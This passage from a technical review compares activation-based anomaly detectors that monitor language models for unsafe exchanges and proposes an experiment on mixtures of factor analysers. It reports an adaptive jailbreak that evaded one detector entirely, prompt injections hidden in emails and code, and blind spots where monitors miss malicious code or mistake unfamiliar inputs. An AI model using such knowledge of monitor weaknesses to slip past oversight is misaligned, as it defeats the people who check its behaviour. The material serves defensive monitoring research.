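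Chen and colleagues ran the nearest thing to a test of local covariances, and it also gave a negative result. They gave each cluster its own covariance matrix over the masked features and scored inputs by Mahalanobis distance. The average AUROC was 0.830, compared with 0.876 for the plain sum of differences over the same range of settings. Mahalanobis distance did better only on GPT-OSS and Gemma, by small margins. It usually did best with the largest regularising constant they tried, and they suggest that the clusters had too few examples to estimate their covariances well. A factor analyser reduces this problem, so the result may not apply to a mixture of factor analysers.

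Chen and colleagues also checked which features distinguished unsafe exchanges from safe ones in the same cluster. Almost none did so just by being active. Of the masked features that were active in most safe or most unsafe exchanges, typically at least 94% were active in most exchanges of both kinds. The difference was in how strongly they were active. This is some evidence against the idea that anomalies appear in directions that vary little in safe data, because features that are often active probably vary a lot in that data. But the mask contained only common features, so the check could not have found an anomaly in a rare one.

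Despite good average results, the global-mask detector also failed to catch a jailbreak that adapts to the model it attacks. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues used the detector to guard Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-1.5B. The jailbreak succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B and 47 of 50 to Qwen2-1.5B, and the detector flagged none of them. The attack was tuned only to stop the model refusing, not to evade the detector.

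### Harmless topics that the detector has not seen

In the main comparison, the safe test exchanges came from the same sources as the training data, so the 5% false-positive rate applies only to familiar kinds of input. Chen and colleagues then added two harmless sources that the detectors had never seen. The first was HellaSwag, with about 10,000 examples that ask for the most plausible continuation of a short description. The second was about 44,000 ordinary requests for help from a collection of conversations between people and an assistant.

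The global-mask detector performed badly, with its AUROC falling to between 0.265 and 0.750. On three models it was below 0.5, which means the detector usually scored a harmless exchange as more anomalous than an unsafe one. The table also gives results after a correction that used some labelled examples. The false-alarm columns give the share of new harmless exchanges that the detector flagged when its threshold was set to flag 5% of familiar ones.

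| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 92.0% | 0.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 83.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 62.2% | 2.6% |

If only a tenth of Ministral's traffic came from the new sources, the monitor's overall false-positive rate would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 73% = 11.8%, more than double the intended 5%.

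The correction rescales the scores in each cluster. If s is the original score of an exchange in cluster c, the new score is

g = a_c s + b_c,

and the estimated probability that the exchange is unsafe is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). Chen and colleagues fitted a_c and b_c to labelled examples, using 1% of the unsafe exchanges, 1% of the new harmless ones and half of the held-out familiar ones. Clusters with few labels stay close to a pair of values fitted to all the labelled examples together.

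If two exchanges in different clusters both have a_c s = 1, but b_c is 2 in the first cluster and −2 in the second, their estimated probabilities of being unsafe are 95% and 27%. Using the same a_c and b_c for every cluster would leave the ranking unchanged, so the improvement comes entirely from differences between clusters. The fit can also make a_c negative, which reverses the ranking in clusters where unsafe exchanges lie closer to the centre than safe ones.

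This works because unsafe and unfamiliar harmless exchanges tend to fall in different clusters. On every model, two to nine clusters contained half of the unsafe exchanges, one to three contained half of the unfamiliar harmless ones, and no cluster was in both groups. One of Llama's clusters contained 60,372 unsafe exchanges and 510 safe ones. Flagging everything in it would catch about 19% of all the unsafe exchanges, with 510 false alarms, without using distance.

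After the correction, the AUROC was 0.962 to 0.986 for the global mask and 0.976 to 0.990 for the learned subspace. The supervised probe reached 0.953 to 0.981 in the same test, and the learned subspace beat it on all six models. This is the study's strongest evidence that dividing activations into regions is useful, though the regions helped by organising labels.

With this correction, the detector no longer relies on safe data alone. The correction uses about 3,100 labelled examples, one per cent of the unsafe exchanges, to determine directly which clusters count as suspicious. The labelled examples came from the same unsafe benchmarks and the same two harmless sources as the test. A third unfamiliar topic could cause the original problem again, and a new kind of attack might fall in a cluster that the correction has marked as harmless.

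The global mask gained part of the benefit with far fewer labels, reaching an AUROC of 0.730 to 0.892 with about ten unsafe examples and a handful from the new harmless sources. An engineer who wanted to avoid unsafe examples could instead add harmless examples from the new topics to the training data, as Feng and colleagues did with Swahili conversations.

### Other detectors fitted to safe data

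Other recent detectors need much less safe data, or do better on particular attacks, but their false-alarm rates are often high. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* describes one that needs only 200 clean examples. The detector scores how the activation changes between layers at the last prompt token, so it can stop a response before the model starts writing.

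On four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the detector caught 92% to 100% of jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted character, and 62% to 100% of milder role-play prompts. It also detected most backdoors. It missed an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered inputs, depending on the model, excluding two models whose hidden behaviour also appeared in their responses to clean inputs. But its false-positive rate was 12% to 22% across the tests, above the intended 10%. The position of a 10% threshold is uncertain with only 200 examples, because only about 20 scores lie above it.

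An even simpler detector reduces each activation to a single angle. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, found the direction of greatest variance in activations from 200 safe prompts. The detector measures the angle between a new activation and this direction, and flags the activation if the angle is unusually large or small. On six versions of two models with 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters, its AUROC for separating harmful from ordinary prompts ranged from 0.937 to 0.964. The precision figures imply false-positive rates of about 7% to 13% when the detector catches 90% of harmful prompts.

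One direction worked better than two, three or four at every layer, which is discouraging for mixtures of factor analysers, which fit thousands. This result calls for caution because the models were tiny, Llorente-Saguer used harmful prompts to choose the layer, and the harmful prompts all came from one benchmark, AdvBench. The harmful prompts' angles varied about a tenth as much as those of ordinary prompts. AdvBench consists largely of short commands in a similar style, so the detector may have responded partly to their wording.

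Two other methods compare each input with its neighbours, so they are local but don't assume that regions are Gaussian. *Manifold trajectory kinetics*, from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), finds the harmless examples closest to a prompt and tracks how their ranking by closeness changes from layer to layer. A detector fitted only to harmless prompts then flags unusual sequences of rankings. On Llama-2-7B, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound malicious. This is much better than most of the other results, but it applies only to jailbreaks and to an older model.

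The second method uses text embeddings from three separate encoders instead of the monitored model's activations. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected about 40,000 safe prompts and took measurements such as how many safe prompts have a new prompt in their immediate neighbourhood. They then fitted a small Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal examples, to 12 such measurements.

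To catch 95% of the offensive posts in one benchmark, the support vector machine had to flag only 2% of safe prompts. The same catch rate meant flagging 17% of safe prompts for AdvBench, 45% for JailbreakBench and 88% for BeaverTails. This suggests that much of the success depends on how different the text looks from the safe prompts. Those were instructions to an assistant, which offensive social media posts do not resemble, but many harmful requests in BeaverTails are written much like harmless ones.

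Ganguly and colleagues also tested a Gaussian mixture fitted directly to the embeddings from one encoder. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on five of six sets of attacks, and only 0.23 on one of them, so it usually rated a harmful prompt as more normal than a safe one. Likelihood fails in a similar way on images, and using embeddings evidently does not always prevent this. An engineer should check for this failure before relying on the likelihood of a mixture fitted to activations.

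None of the detection rates above measures inputs designed to look typical to the detector.

### Whether unusual inputs are the unsafe ones

Tests of prompt injection show the difference between the two ideas most clearly. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model has to process, such as an email. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* describes tests with hidden instructions that were harmless in themselves, such as a request to answer in a simple cipher, and with others that contained malicious code.

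The detector flagged every harmless instruction, such as a request to use a cipher, in both emails and programming questions. It also flagged all the malicious code in emails. But in programming questions, where code is normal, it flagged only 43% of the malicious code on Llama-3-8B, missing more than half of the most dangerous inputs. On Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, it flagged all the malicious code in both settings, so a more capable model may represent the difference between malicious and ordinary code more clearly.

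As a control, the same work tested harmful requests that used no jailbreak. The detector flagged 27% of them on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. Since it also flagged well over 10% of clean inputs, the Llama figure shows only a weak response to harmful content. The detector was much better at picking up a request's unusual form than its dangerous content.

Models sometimes fail on ordinary inputs. When models answered questions based on common misconceptions, the detector's AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was between 0.48 and 0.58. The detector scores the activation before the model answers, when a question the model will get wrong can look just like one it will get right.

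Detecting unusual inputs is useful in itself when an operator wants to keep an assistant to its intended subject. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built a detector for this purpose in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*. They fitted it only to text on the intended subject, recording which SAE features tend to follow one another from layer to layer in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In one analysis, a record of familiar features alone gave an AUROC of 0.845, while a record of familiar pairs in adjacent layers gave 0.916.

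A customer-service company might want to reject a question about Icelandic law, but for a safety monitor that rejection is a false alarm. Even the pairs flagged 39% of on-topic text when catching 95% of off-topic text, and the full method was worse at separating categories within one dataset than texts from different datasets. Safety monitors often face the harder case, because harmful and harmless requests can share a subject, a format and most of their words.

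Unsafe inputs can also look familiar because of how the designer chooses the normal data. Chen and colleagues included examples of refused attacks in their safe set. That is sensible for a detector that reads responses, but a detector that reads prompts would learn from the same data to treat attack prompts as normal. The designer therefore has to decide whether "normal" means an ordinary request, an ordinary response or an ordinary way of processing the request, and then choose the training examples and the token whose activations the detector reads to match.

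### The missing experiment

No published test appears to compare equal and varied latent dimensions in a mixture of factor analysers that monitors a language model. Such a test could use data like Chen and colleagues' safe exchanges with Llama-3-8B. All detectors should use the same raw activations, from the same layer and token, and have roughly the same number of parameters.

Suppose the mixture has 100 components. Each needs a mean and a set of noise variances, which together take up two vectors of 4,096 numbers. With ten factors per component, the loadings add another 1,000 vectors, for a total of 1,200 vectors, or about 4.9 million parameters. The experiment could then compare:

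- a mixture with ten factors in every component;
- a mixture with the same 1,000 factors divided unequally between components;
- a mixture with the same unequal numbers assigned to components at random;
- a diagonal mixture with 600 components, each using two vectors;
- one factor analyser with 1,198 factors, plus its mean and noise variances.

The comparison should include a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix as a reference, although it has about 1.7 times as many parameters. To divide the factors in the second mixture, the engineer could give each component one factor, then repeatedly add a factor wherever it most improves the likelihood of held-out safe activations, until all 1,000 are used. Comparing this mixture with the random version would show whether any improvement comes from matching each component's dimension to its region or just from using unequal dimensions.

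The safe data need to be split into three separate parts, for fitting the model, setting the thresholds and checking the false-positive rate. Using 80% of the 206,000 exchanges for fitting would give each component about 1,650 on average, and the other two parts would get 10% each. Unsafe examples should not influence the choice of layer, number of components, dimensions or thresholds, because that would repeat the main weakness of the existing comparison.

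Each mixture should be scored in two ways, by its overall likelihood and by the tail probability of D² within the nearest component. Likelihoods are hard to compare between components with different dimensions, so a varied mixture could do worse on likelihood alone even if it described each region better. For an average component, a 5% threshold would depend on about ten of its 206 calibration examples. That is enough for a first comparison, but a 1% threshold would need more data.

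Tests of these detectors need to include new harmless topics. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) offers a possible design, which leaves each of 18 datasets out of training in turn and uses it as the test set. In the missing experiment, the engineer would leave out one harmless source at a time, such as programming or medical questions, refit every detector, and measure how many exchanges from that source it flags. Harmless requests that sound dangerous should form a separate group, since an average over all harmless inputs could hide a high false-alarm rate on them.

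The main result should be the share of unsafe exchanges caught at a 5% false-positive rate, reported separately for each kind of attack. The engineer should measure this first with the threshold set on familiar topics, then with the threshold reset to give a 5% false-positive rate on a fixed mixture of familiar and new topics. The second measurement is needed because a detector can catch more attacks simply by flagging more of everything unfamiliar. The reset threshold has to be set using harmless examples from the new topics, so the second result shows how well the scores separate harmless from unsafe exchanges, not how the monitor would perform when those topics first appeared.

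With 10,000 unsafe exchanges, the sampling error in a detection rate near 50% would be about half a percentage point, or more if many attacks are similar. The engineer should also fit every mixture several times from different starting values. A five-point difference that appears in every run would be convincing, but a half-point difference would be too close to the sampling error.

If the diagonal mixture performs as well as the others, the extra centres matter and the local directions do not. If the single factor analyser performs as well, the directions need not be local. Varying the number of factors between components is justified only if that mixture outperforms both the one with equal numbers and the one with randomly assigned numbers. It might perform better on familiar topics but worse on new ones, because a component with three factors allows for less harmless variation than one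 with ten.
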